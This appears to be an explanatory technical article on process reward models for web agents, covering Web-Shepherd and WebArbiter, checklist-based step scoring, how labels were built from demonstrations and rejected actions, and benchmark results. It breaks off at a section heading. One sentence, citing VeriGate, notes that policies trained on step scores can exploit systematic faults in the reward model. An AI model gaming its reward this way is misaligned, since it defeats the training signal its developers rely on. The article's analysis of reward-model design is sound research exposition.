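# Process reward models for web agents, and how checklist judges fail when pages differ from what they expect

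## Web agents and the problem of rewarding single steps

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by clicking, typing, scrolling and loading pages in a browser. A process reward model for web agents is a second model, trained to score each step to distinguish good steps from bad ones before the task ends. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) present what they believe to be the first such model, which scores steps against a checklist of subgoals written before the task starts. In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that such checklists fail when a page's layout or the meaning of its elements changes, and their model writes new criteria at every step.

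### A task in the browser

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their training data with a short task. The instruction is "Find the 2026 conference submission page on the ICLR website" (ICLR is a machine-learning conference). The agent has already searched for "ICLR" and clicked the link to the conference homepage. It now receives that page as an accessibility tree, a text listing of the page's elements with their roles and labels. Some of the lines are:

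```
[359] link 'Home'
[380] button 'Select Year (2026)'
[391] button 'Calls'
[396] button 'Guides'
[403] heading 'ICLR 2026'
```

The number in brackets is the element ID. Actions use this number to identify their targets, so to press the "Calls" button, an agent issues `click [391]`. The page changes, the browser supplies a new tree, and the agent chooses its next action. A trajectory is the sequence of page observations and actions in one attempt. In this dataset, each action comes with a sentence or two of reasoning, which the judge (any model that scores an agent's steps or results) also reads.

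In this example, the judge must choose between clicking "Call for Papers" and clicking "About". The label marks "Call for Papers" as the better action, though the reasoning given for "About" is sensible enough, since a page about the conference might well link to submission details. Neither link appears in the tree lines that Zhang and colleagues print, where the closest match is the "Calls" button. A person would guess that "Calls" leads to the call for papers, and a text-only judge has to make the same guess from a single word.

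Much of the later work uses *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which provides self-hosted versions of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a store's content-management system. WebArena can present a page as raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. The tree is shorter than the HTML, which matters because the text has to fit into the model's input. How much of the page the tree includes depends on the program that produces it. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on agents that spend more steps exploring, shows two versions of the same store-administration page. The full version includes a note that the "All Store Views" button opens a menu, and the simplified version omits it.

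WebArena's agents can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, and go to an address or back to the previous page. The agent also decides when to stop, either because the task is complete or, under the definition in *WARC-Bench* (2025), because the task is infeasible.

### The formal picture

Researchers usually describe this setting as a partially observable Markov decision process. It has five parts:

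- The **state** is everything that is true of the site at a given moment, including database entries that the agent never sees.
- The **observation** is the part that the browser shows.
- An **action** is one browser command.
- The **transition function** gives the state that follows when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state. In WebArena the site's own code fixes it, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
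- The **reward function** measures success.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent must infer the state from what is on the page, and so must a judge. The policy is the model that proposes the next action based on the instruction, the current observation and the history so far.

WebArena has 812 tasks, each with a program that checks the result. If the task is to place an order, the program checks that the order exists, and if it is to answer a question, the program compares the answer with a reference. Zhou and colleagues chose this over comparing the agent's clicks with a model solution because there are usually several valid ways to reach the same goal on a site. The drawback is that the program returns only one number for the whole attempt.

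### Credit assignment

Suppose an agent is told to order the cheapest kettle that arrives by Friday. It opens the shop (step 1), searches for kettles (step 2), and at step 3 ticks "Free delivery" instead of "Delivery by Friday". It then sorts the results by price, opens the first one, adds it to the cart, opens the cart, fills in the address, selects a payment method and, at step 10, places the order. Steps 4 to 10 are what a careful shopper would do with the same list of results. But the kettle will arrive on Monday, so the checking program marks the task as failed.

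The fail is one bit of information, and the first mistake could be at any of the ten steps. A training method that applies the result equally to every step makes the search at step 2 less likely in future, by as much as the wrong tick at step 3. After a success, it rewards pointless detours as much as the steps that helped. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment. Comparing many attempts at the same task can solve this problem statistically. If attempts that tick the right box at step 3 succeed more often than attempts that don't, the difference is credited to step 3. Some methods compute step credit from outcomes in roughly this way, but they need many attempts, some of which must succeed.

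When this line of work began, few attempts at long tasks succeeded. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks that require looking at images. Without search, the agent completed 34.2% of the tasks that take a person three actions or fewer, and 10.2% of those that take ten or more. When nearly every attempt at a task fails, pass-or-fail rewards give a training method almost no differences to learn from. *ARBOR* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that answer questions by searching, and notes that most work on them still rewards only the final answer.

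### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model scores a finished attempt as a whole. A process reward model scores each step, based on the instruction, the previous steps and the step itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward for the full attempt as the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, where *t* is the last step. Scoring each step lets a model learn more from failed attempts. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained both kinds of model on mathematics and noted that the two kinds of label carry the same information for a correct solution. For a wrong solution, both labels show that there is a mistake, but only the process label shows where it is.

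For the kettle, an ideal process reward model would score steps 1 and 2 high and step 3 low. Step 4 is harder to score because sorting by price is sensible given the list, but the best action is to go back and fix the filter. In mathematics, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect by convention. That works less well on a website, where an agent can often repair an error in one click. Several actions may also be right at once, such as typing straight into a search box or clicking the box first. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single agent action, unlike that of a step in a proof, is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from what happens later.

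Judges score steps in one of two formats. In pointwise judging, the model rates one action alone. Kim and colleagues prompted untrained models to rate actions from 1 (unrelated or redundant) to 5 (directly achieves a key part of the goal). In pairwise judging, the model sees two candidate actions for the same page and picks the better one, as WebArbiter does. Pointwise scores can be compared between steps, so a developer can see where progress stalls, but they produce ties, which Kim and colleagues break by executing the action that the policy proposed more often. Pairwise judging avoids ties but gives no score to compare across steps. Finding the best of five candidates also takes four comparisons, and the judge may favour whichever action comes first in the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues let the correct action appear in either position in their test data.

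The choice of scale affects pointwise judges too. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the correct action from five at states taken from WebArena. It ranked that action first 37.7% of the time with the five-point scale and 20.3% with three labels (helpful, neutral, not helpful), about the same as picking at random. They conclude that the finer scale is consistently better, but in their results the open model Qwen-2.5-VL-72B did better with three labels on two of the four test sets.

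### Why choosing among finished attempts fails

In mathematics, an outcome reward model is useful even at inference time. A language model writes many solutions, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees the top one. The discarded solutions waste only computing time.

For some web tasks, an agent cannot safely make several attempts and let a judge choose the best. Kim and colleagues give the example of booking a plane ticket, where an agent that makes eight attempts may buy eight non-refundable tickets. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about submitting a wrong form. The judge has to evaluate actions like these before the agent takes them.

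Kim and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that outcome reward models cannot be part of test-time methods for web navigation at all. Many tasks only involve reading pages, and an agent can repeat those without harm. In a test environment, a researcher can also reset the site between attempts. Koh and colleagues used such an environment to compare choosing among finished attempts with tree search, in which the agent tries an action, looks at the page it leads to and backs up if another branch looks better. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, choosing among finished attempts raised GPT-4o's success rate from 24.5% to about 30%, levelling off at around seven attempts. Tree search reached 37.0% with its largest budget.

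Tree search is also difficult to use for purchases. Koh and colleagues' program backs up by resetting the site and replaying the actions that led to the branching point, but a customer cannot reset a real shop. They say that real-world use would have to exclude "destructive" actions, meaning those that are hard to reverse, such as placing an order. Scoring the candidate actions before executing any of them avoids the reset, but a purchase is still just as hard to undo if the judge scores the wrong action highest.

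### What a step score is for

The most common use of step rewards is choosing the next action. The policy proposes several candidates, the judge scores them, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. This method, called reward-guided search, only requires the judge to rank the candidate actions on a single page correctly.

The judge's written explanation can also serve as feedback, which the policy uses to revise its action before executing it. Kim and colleagues trigger a revision when the score drops below that of the previous step, so the scores also have to be comparable from one page to the next.

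The third use is training the policy by reinforcement learning, with the step score as the reward. Kim and colleagues left this for future work because of the computing resources it needs. It is probably also the hardest test of a judge. During search, an error in the judge matters only if one of a few candidates triggers it, whereas training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, warns that policies trained directly on such scores can exploit systematic faults in the reward model without reasoning any better.

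### Origins in mathematics, and the first web judges

Step rewards for language models come from work on mathematical reasoning in 2022 and 2023. Uesato and colleagues ran what they call the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on final answers and feedback on individual steps, using grade-school word problems. Training on final answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as training on human-written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But among solutions with a correct final answer, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when the model had learned directly from final answers, against 3.8% for the best process-based method.

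Uesato and colleagues also report a result that blurs the contrast between outcome and process reward models. The predictions of a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the model's own training labels. They caution that this may be particular to their dataset, and it would be risky to expect it in long browser tasks. Lightman and colleagues then moved to harder problems and collected 800,000 step labels from human annotators. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems and clearly outperformed the outcome reward model.

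Web agents had no trained judges of this kind until 2025. Developers instead prompted a general model, and the best-documented case is Koh and colleagues' 2024 tree search. Their judge, GPT-4o, received the instruction, the screenshots so far, the past actions and the current address. It classified the attempt as a success (1), a failure still on track to succeed (0.5) or any other failure (0). It judged each action by the resulting page, after the agent had already taken the action. Search with this judge raised the success rate on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%.

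A single reading from the judge was unreliable, so the program averaged 20 readings for every page. On the 200 VisualWebArena tasks, search succeeded 28.5% of the time with one reading and 37.0% with 20. It succeeded 43.5% of the time when the benchmark's own checking program replaced the judge, so the judge's remaining errors lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points.

The method was also slow and expensive. Koh and colleagues estimated that a search could need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without one. Kim and colleagues estimated that tree search with GPT-4o over WebArena's 812 tasks would cost about $14,000, or about $17 per task. Judging accounts for only part of that sum, since Koh and colleagues estimated that proposing an action cost about twice as much as scoring a page. These figures are dated because they rest on the prices and abilities of a 2024 model,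 but researchers continued to use tree search, and *WebOperator* (2025) still compared itself mainly with three GPT-4o systems. Kim and colleagues calculated that judging alone cost $435.74 per 1,000 instances with GPT-4o and $4.67 with the smaller version of their own trained model.

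## Building training data from expert demonstrations and rejected actions

A process reward model learns from examples of good and bad actions on the same page. Kim and colleagues found no dataset of this kind for web agents, so they built one, the WebPRM Collection, and trained Web-Shepherd on it. Zhang and colleagues later trained WebArbiter on the same data, so errors in the labels can affect both Web-Shepherd, which judges by checklist, and WebArbiter, which is meant to replace it.

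For each task, the collection contains the instruction, the page at every step, a checklist, the expert's action at every step (the "chosen" action) and a set of rejected actions. A rejected action is an alternative to the expert's action at the same state that the dataset labels as worse. People wrote the instructions and recorded the chosen actions, while language models produced the checklists and rejected actions.

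### Recording the demonstrations

Kim and colleagues started from the websites in Mind2Web, an earlier dataset of tasks that people had recorded on real sites. Their recording tool used Playwright, a program that controls the browser, so they dropped every site that blocks such programs by refusing the connection or demanding a CAPTCHA, which left 50 sites.

Project managers trained the annotators for three hours. The training covered the recording tool, how to write a good instruction, examples of good and bad trajectories, and how an agent's browsing differs from a person's. Each annotator then took three or four sites and wrote five easy, ten medium and five hard tasks for each site. Typical goals were to book a reservation, look up information or change a user profile.

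Next, the annotators carried out their own tasks. They picked an action type such as "fill" from a panel and entered its argument, such as "sony headphone", so the recordings contain the same kind of commands an agent issues. The tool also let them undo their last action.

Finally, the annotators wrote a program in WebArena's format to check the result of each task. A script ran each program on the annotator's own demonstration, and the annotator had to revise any program that did not return a success. This catches programs that are too strict but not those that are too lenient, because the demonstration is always a successful attempt.

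Reviewers then checked every task by hand and discarded 15% of them, including those with recordings they could not reproduce or instructions that were too vague. The plan was for 1,000 tasks, 20 on each of 50 sites, and 851 remained after the review: 244 easy, 426 medium and 181 hard. If the annotators filled their quotas, the review removed about 2% of the easy tasks, 15% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. Hard tasks also have the longest demonstrations, with a median of about 20 steps, compared with 5 for easy tasks and 9 for medium ones. The collection therefore has less data on long tasks than planned.

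### What language models added

The dataset includes reasoning for each action, but the human recordings did not, so Kim and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-VL-72B write it afterwards. The model received the page, the expert's action and a screenshot of the page after the action, and explained why the expert had chosen that action.

The reasoning for the expert's actions was written with knowledge of what each action did, while the policies that proposed the rejected actions had to give their reasons before seeing the result. A judge trained on both could learn to recognise explanations written in hindsight as well as better actions. Recognising hindsight would help it in training but not on live tasks, where every candidate comes from a policy that cannot see the next page.

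GPT-4o wrote the checklists. It received the instruction and the full demonstration, including the added reasoning, and had to write a short analysis of the task before listing the subgoals. Kim and colleagues blame the lack of this analysis for the poor checklists from an early version of their model. Those checklists scored 2.97 out of 5 with GPT-4o as the grader, while those from a later model trained only to write checklists scored 4.21.

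The checklists are coarse on purpose. If the expert set filter A and then filter B, the checklist has a single item for filtering, so an agent that sets them in the opposite order can still satisfy it. Checklists for easy tasks have three or four items, and the others have four or five.

Because 851 checklists were too few to train on, Kim and colleagues took another 1,000 instructions from Mind2Web and had GPT-4o write a checklist for each. They then had the model invent new instructions and write checklists for those, which brought the total to about 3,600. More than three-quarters of the checklists have no demonstration from the collection behind them. For an invented task, GPT-4o could only guess which features the site offers. This may be one reason why their judge's checklists included non-existent site features, which Kim and colleagues list among the judge's three most frequent sources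 of error.

### Sampling and filtering the rejected actions

To get rejected actions, Kim and colleagues showed several models the pages from the demonstrations and collected the actions they proposed. The models included Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, with and without screenshots, and a small Qwen-2.5-3B model fine-tuned on the human demonstrations. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to propose actions that differed from the expert's. They kept up to five rejected actions for each chosen one.

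But an action can differ from the expert's and still be right. Kim and colleagues tried to remove such cases with rules that depend on what the expert did:

- When the expert clicked on an element, the rule rejects a candidate that targets a different element ID, unless the two actions are equivalent in meaning. On the ICLR page, if the expert clicked "Calls" (`click [391]`), a click on "Home" (`click [359]`) counts as rejected.
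- When the expert filled in a field, the rule rejects candidates that target another element or enter unrelated text. If the expert typed "Sony Camera" into the search box, typing "garden chairs" counts as rejected. Clicking the search box first does not, since the two actions target the same element and differ only in order.
- When the expert scrolled, the rule rejects every candidate of another type. If the expert scrolled down to look for a "Save" button, any click counts as rejected.

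The scroll rule also applies when the expert went directly to a URL or sent a message to the user, though GPT-4o also checks the content of messages. If the expert dragged an element, the rule applies to every candidate except those that drag, scroll or hover.

The scroll rule is the crudest of these. Some accessibility trees list elements below the visible part of the page, so an agent that reads one can click "Save" without scrolling. The rule would label this shortcut a mistake. Scrolling is one of the three most common action types in the demonstrations, so the rule applies often. It also helps explain why scrolls make up a smaller share of the rejected actions than of the chosen ones, and clicks a larger share. A judge could learn a general preference for scrolling from this imbalance, an issue Kim and colleagues leave for future work.

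The click rule has a different weakness. It compares two ID numbers, but whether two actions are equivalent depends on what each one does on that site. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their filter "cannot guarantee correctness in all cases".

### Reconciling the published sizes

The two papers give different sizes for the same data because they count different things.

| What is counted | Number |
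|---|---|
| Chosen actions | 9,473 |
| Rejected actions | 30,960 |
| Chosen and rejected actions together | 40,433 |
| WebArbiter's examples for the first training stage | 9,642 |
| WebArbiter's pairs for the second training stage | 18,921 |
| WebArbiter's two stages together | 28,563 |

Kim and colleagues report "40K step-level preference pairs" in their abstract, but 40,000 is the number of actions. A pair consists of one chosen and one rejected action, so the data can yield at most 30,960 pairs. Each chosen action has about 3.3 rejected alternatives on average. The preference data released on the *WebShepherd* page on Hugging Face has about 9,460 rows, which suggests that each row holds one chosen action and all its rejected alternatives.

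Zhang and colleagues report 30,000 pairs in their paper, and the exact counts come from the data they released. Those counts total about 2,400 less than the maximum, possibly because the model's input limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) excluded states with long pages. Zhang and colleagues also describe the pairs as drawn from Mind2Web. The sites come from Mind2Web's list, but Kim and colleagues' annotators wrote and recorded the tasks.

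### How a valid route gets a bad label

Suppose that the shop in the kettle example is one of the 50 sites, and that its homepage includes these elements:

```
[118] link 'Kitchen'
[142] textbox 'Search the shop'
[167] link 'Offers'
```

The annotator clicks "Kitchen" (`click [118]`) and finds the kettles in a submenu on the next page. On the same homepage, one policy proposes typing "kettle" into the search box (`fill [142] "kettle"`). Both routes lead to a list of kettles, and the search may be quicker.

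The filter compares the candidate action with the expert's. The expert clicked the "Kitchen" category, element 118, and the candidate uses the search box, element 142, so the IDs do not match. The actions are not equivalent either, because opening a category and searching the whole shop lead to different pages. The exception for clicking and filling does not apply, since it only covers two actions on the same element. The search therefore enters the dataset as a rejected action. If the annotator had used the search box, the filter would have rejected the click on "Kitchen" instead, so the label depends on which route one person happened to take.

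This matters less if annotators' habits differ. If half of them search and half use menus, the errors partly cancel out over many tasks. But each annotator covered three or four sites, so unless several people shared a site, one person's habits determined every label on it. Sites with many routes to the same function are not rare. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that tasks on GitLab, a code-hosting service, frequently have several equivalent paths.

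A checklist does not remove the problem, because an item such as "Find the kettles" fits the search just as well as the menu. Web-Shepherd learns to score actions from chosen and rejected examples, and the search is one of the rejected ones. To fit both the checklist and that label, the model has to learn that searching somehow makes less progress than using the menu.

WebArbiter learns the same preference more directly, without a checklist. In the first training stage, it imitates explanations by OpenAI's o3 that end by selecting the labelled action. In the second, it receives a reward of +1 if its choice matches the label and −1 if it does not, so it is penalized for preferring the search even when its reasons are good.

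The demonstrations also leave out most situations where an agent has already made a mistake, such as choosing the wrong delivery filter in the kettle task. An annotator who ticked the wrong box could undo it in the tool, and the reviewers kept only successful trajectories. The judge is therefore trained on few examples of good recovery, although real agents often need to recover from mistakes.

Neither bias is likely to show up in the judges' benchmark scores. Both teams manually removed rejected actions that might be valid from their test sets, but they do not describe doing the same for the training data. This makes the test labels more reliable, but it also means that the test does not penalize a judge for marking down valid alternatives.

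### The value of extra rejected actions

Sampling more rejected actions gives the judge more mistakes to learn from, but also more valid actions wrongly labeled as mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared a judge trained with one rejected action per chosen action to one trained with four. Each judge guided a GPT-4o-mini agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected checking programs. The agent completed 41 tasks (24.85%) with the first judge and 53 (32.12%) with the second, compared with 39 without a judge.

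Kim and colleagues label both judges as the 8B version of Web-Shepherd, which has eight billion parameters. But the 1:4 judge's results on every site are identical to those of the 3B version in their main results, where the 8B version reaches 34.55%. The experiment most likely used the 3B version and was mislabeled.

The result favours more rejected actions, but it is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues do not give the sizes of the two training sets. If both contained all the chosen actions, the second set was also much larger, so the improvement may be due to the amount of data rather than the ratio. The difference is also only 12 tasks out of 165, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two independent runs about one time in seven.

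The improvement also came entirely from the shopping, store-administration and map tasks. On GitLab and the forum, the agent's success rate was the same with either judge as with none. Biased labels could explain this for GitLab, which has many equivalent routes, but the agent completed 11 of 32 tasks there in each case, and that sample is too small to show whether they do.

### Other sources of step labels

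Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected actions were valid. If 1% of them were, that would be about 310 actions. Other teams have compared their step labels with human judgements, though they produced the labels in different ways.

Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, built their training data from 10,000 attempts by GPT-4o at tasks on websites, Android phones and desktop computers, rather than from demonstrations. They turned these attempts into 110,000 automatically labeled pairs of actions. Each step received five scores. A program computed three by continuing the attempt several times from that step and checking the results. GPT-4o supplied the other two, one for whether the step was relevant to the task and one for whether it followed sensibly from the previous step.

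People then picked the better action in a sample of these pairs, without knowing the automatic scores. They agreed with the labels least often on which action was more likely to lead to success (78.8% of 2,000 cases) and most often on which one followed better from the previous step (93.5% of 2,000). For a step's contribution to the task, agreement was 87.9%. Likelihood of success, where agreement was lowest, is the score closest to what a judge of single steps has to assess. The disagreements include every kind, not only valid actions marked as wrong, and the rates can't be assumed to hold for Kim and colleagues' data. Still, they suggest that it would be unwise to assume an error rate near zero.

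Under this method, searching for "kettle" can get a good score because many attempts that continue from the search results will succeed. The environment has to allow repeated attempts from the same point, which is why Miao and colleagues used benchmarks instead of live sites. *TGPO* (2025) also avoids manual labels for web agents by arranging trajectories in a tree and computing step rewards from it. However, labels based on results can be wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes reasoning models whose wrong steps get good labels because the model later corrects itself, and whose right steps get bad labels because it later fails.

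A third option is to have a model label the steps, with some help from people. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) does this for agents that analyse data. One model first reviews the steps and explains the errors. Human experts check the explanations for each type of error, and these explanations are then used as examples in the prompt for a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which assigns the final labels. In 100 manual spot checks, 86.0% of the labels were correct. With this sample size, the true figure could be about seven percentage points higher or lower, and labelling data analysis steps may be easier or harder than labelling a web agent's clicks.

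*PRO-CUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, addresses the single-route problem. It criticises rewarding an agent only for matching the expert's action type, target element and text, because this can punish valid alternatives and requires a verified expert action at every state. It instead uses a model that reads the instruction, the previous actions and the proposed action, then grades the proposed action as acceptable or not. The agent can therefore also train on states from failed attempts, including those where it needs to recover from a mistake.

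The labels are then only as good as the grader. GPT-4o, prompted without a checklist, usually failed to rank the expert's action first. Newer models are stronger, and judging whether one action is acceptable is easier than ranking five, but a grader can still favor some routes over others.

*PRO-CUA* argues that a single wrong grade matters less in training than during search, because each training update combines grades from many states and sampled actions. This holds for errors that vary from case to case. But if a judge has learned from one annotator's habits to give low grades for using the search box, it will do so in thousands of cases, and averaging will not correct the error.

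## How a checklist judge scores a step

Web-Shepherd uses one model, trained on this data, to write the checklist and score actions against it. Kim and colleagues trained the 3B and 8B versions by adding a small set of new weights to open Qwen models. Training took about 16 GPU-hours.

### Writing the checklist

The model writes the checklist from the user's instruction and the address of the starting page. It has not yet read that page or any other. Like the training examples, its answer opens with a short analysis, followed by the list with a brief description of each item. For the kettle order, the list might be:

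1. Find the kettles: open a list of the kettles on sale.
2. Narrow the results: show kettles that arrive by Friday, cheapest first.
3. Place the order: buy the cheapest suitable kettle.

The list stays the same until the task ends. Item 2 only works if the shop can filter by delivery date and sort by price. The model can only guess whether it can from the web address and what it learned about shops in training.

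When Kim and colleagues had untrained models write checklists for comparison, they had to instruct the models in the prompt to merge related actions into one item, leave out minor steps such as scrolling and hovering, and stop at five items. Web-Shepherd's own prompt is only a few lines long because the model learned these conventions from its training examples.

### Marking the items

At each step the model reads the instruction, the history, the current address, the accessibility tree, the checklist and the proposed action with the agent's reasoning. It first writes a paragraph of feedback on whether the reasoning is sound and whether the action moves the task forward. Then it gives every item one of three labels:

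- **Yes:** the current action or an earlier one fully satisfies the item.
- **In Progress:** the agent has made meaningful partial progress on the item.
- **No:** the agent has made no progress, or the evidence is unclear or insufficient.

The judge scores an action before the agent executes it, so a "Yes" can be a prediction. If the agent proposes a click on "Place order", the judge has to predict from the button's name whether the click will complete item 3.

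The definition of "Yes" also has a gap, because an item counts as satisfied if an earlier action satisfied it, even if the current action undoes that work. For example, if the agent has set the Friday filter and now proposes to clear it, a literal reading of the prompt still allows a "Yes" for item 2. A capable model may mark the item down anyway, but there is no label for an action that makes things worse.

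Kim and colleagues train the model by next-token prediction, the same objective that language models use to learn ordinary text. The target text *y* consists of the feedback followed by the labels, and the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *C*, *o*, *a*)

where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the target, *C* the checklist, *o* the current page and *a* the proposed action. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the target a high probability.

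This loss doesn't compare chosen actions with rejected ones. The model trains on them as separate examples and learns the difference only from their target texts. Kim and colleagues explain how they collected the checklists and actions, but not how they produced the feedback and item labels in the targets. This matters for valid actions that their filter wrongly rejected, such as searching for "kettle" when the annotator used the menu, because the target text determines which item, if any, the model learns to mark down.

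### From labels to a score

The simplest score would count each printed "Yes" as 1, each "In Progress" as 0.5 and each "No" as 0, then take the mean. Web-Shepherd instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to the labels. Just before the model prints a label, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program measures how much probability falls on each label. The program also counts variants, so "Done" and "Completed" count towards "Yes", and "Pending" and "Partial" towards "In Progress".

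The program samples five responses for every action. They differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. The final score is the average over these responses:

*r*(*o*, *a*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ (1/*L*) Σₗ [ *P*ₖₗ(Yes) + 0.5 × *P*ₖₗ(In Progress) ]

Here *K* is the number of responses, *L* is the number of checklist items, and *P*ₖₗ is the probability of a label for item *l* in response *k*. The score lies between 0 and 1.

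This is a corrected version of the formula that Kim and colleagues print, in which the inner sum runs over the items but the probabilities inside it have no item index. They introduce the formula as the reward for each checklist item and then define the same symbol as the score of one response. They also call the last step an average but don't divide the sum by *K*. This doesn't change which action wins, since every candidate gets the same number of responses.

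### A worked example

Suppose the agent is looking at search results for "kettle", and the policy proposes two actions, ticking "Delivery by Friday" or ticking "Free delivery". The table shows invented probabilities for one judge response to each action. A checklist item's score is P(Yes) plus half of P(In Progress).

| Checklist item | Delivery by Friday: Yes | In Progress | Item score | Free delivery: Yes | In Progress | Item score |
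|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the kettles | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 2. Narrow the results | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3. Place the order | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mean | | | **0.54** | | | **0.43** |

The agent ticks "Delivery by Friday". Almost all of the difference comes from item 2, because the agent has already finished item 1 and neither action makes much progress on item 3.

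The two actions would tie at 0.5 if the score used only the printed labels, because the most likely labels for both are "Yes", "In Progress" and "No". The probabilities show that the model was much less sure about "Free delivery".

The example also shows that the score measures total progress on the task, including earlier steps. On the payment page, with items 1 and 2 complete, even a pointless click would score about 0.67. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an action helped, unless it can be compared with another score from the same page or the previous step. When Kim and colleagues plotted the scores over 30 successful and 30 failed attempts, the scores rose steadily in the successful attempts and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones.

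*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) separates the two quantities. It measures progress, *P*(*t*), as the share of subgoals that hold after step *t*, usually with equal weights. A step's value is the change in progress, *P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1), which is negative if the agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves a correct state. Clearing the Friday filter would therefore have a negative value. But this method relies on recorded evidence of what the step did, so it can't help an agent choose an action beforehand.

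### Tests of the scoring method

Kim and colleagues tested their design on 776 states from 220 tasks, each with one correct action and four rejected ones. Step accuracy is the share of states where the correct action gets the highest score. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks where this happens at every step. The table gives both as percentages.

| Scoring method | 3B: step | 3B: trajectory | 8B: step | 8B: trajectory |
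|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, printed labels | 60.7 | 12.2 | 67.4 | 14.8 |
| One response, probabilities | 77.0 | 43.1 | 79.2 | 48.2 |
| Five responses, printed labels | 75.2 | 29.5 | 82.9 | 51.6 |
| Five responses, probabilities | 81.2 | 51.4 | 86.1 | 63.7 |

Most of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties between candidates. With three items and three labels, only seven scores are possible, and at any given step most items have the same label for every candidate. Using probabilities or averaging several responses breaks these ties. Trajectory accuracy improves most because a single tie or mistake is enough to fail a task.

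These figures are equally weighted averages over four test sets. The WebArena set appears to have only 20 tasks, so one of them moves the average trajectory accuracy by more than a point. That is too little to affect the main result, a 49-point difference for the 8B model.

There is less evidence for the "In Progress" label. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a checklist for each task and had it mark the items with and without this label. With the label, step accuracy rose from 33.5% to 40.7% and trajectory accuracy from 5.2% to 11.3%, so they adopted it for Web-Shepherd. They don't report the same test for the trained model, or any test of a weight other than 0.5.

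They also compared next-token prediction with the Bradley-Terry loss, a common choice for reward models trained on human preferences. The Bradley-Terry model gives each action a score *r*. The probability that the chosen action *a*⁺ beats the rejected action *a*⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(*a*⁺ beats *a*⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*a*⁻) − *r*(*a*⁺)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If both actions score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen action scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Unlike next-token prediction, this loss directly trains the model to rank actions.

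The 3B model ranked actions less accurately when Kim and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data. The gap was largest on WebArena, whose sites are not in the training data. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry version makes poor use of the checklist. But a Bradley-Terry model normally outputs a number without writing any feedback first, so the comparison may have changed both the loss and whether the model wrote feedback. In another test, Web-Shepherd did substantially worse without the feedback or without the checklist, so the missing feedback could account for some of the gap.

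### How much the checklist matters

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each checklist against a reference list for the same task. Web-Shepherd's checklists scored 3.86 (3B) and 3.91 (8B) out of 5, below the 4.14 scored by GPT-4o-mini, which was not fine-tuned for the task. They also scored below those from a separate model that only writes checklists, so learning to write checklists and score steps together seems to lower checklist quality somewhat. Every model scored lowest on covering all the key steps, which suggests that omissions are a bigger problem than wrong items. GPT-4o also wrote the checklists in the training data, so it may have graded lists like its own more highly.

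The effect on scoring is clearer. The next table shows average step accuracy over the four test sets when a judge has no checklist, a checklist it wrote itself, or the reference checklist. All the judges read text only.

| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Reference checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 30.5% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.6% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 25.8% | 28.1% | 34.8% |
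| Web-Shepherd 3B | – | 78.7% | 81.2% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | – | 81.9% | 86.1% |

All three untrained models did better with a checklist, but GPT-4o gained only about 4 points from its own list, compared with 19 from the reference list. On the WebArena states, its own list made it slightly worse. No agent has a reference list for a new task, so the middle column is the better guide to real use. If GPT-4o saw the expert's actions when it wrote the reference lists, as it did for the training lists, the reference lists may also reveal part of the expert's route.

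GPT-4o-mini's gain comes partly from having a finer rating scale. Without a checklist, it rated each action from 1 to 5, and its result of 11.7% was below the 20% expected from random guessing. This suggests that it often gave several actions the same rating and that the test counted ties as errors. A checklist gives it more ways to tell two actions apart, regardless of what the items are.

Step accuracy also depends heavily on the model that applies the list. In the table, GPT-4o and Web-Shepherd 8B differ by 35 points even though they use the same reference lists. Kim and colleagues likewise found that better lists make scores more reliable only up to a limit set by the judge's ability.

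### The case for checklists

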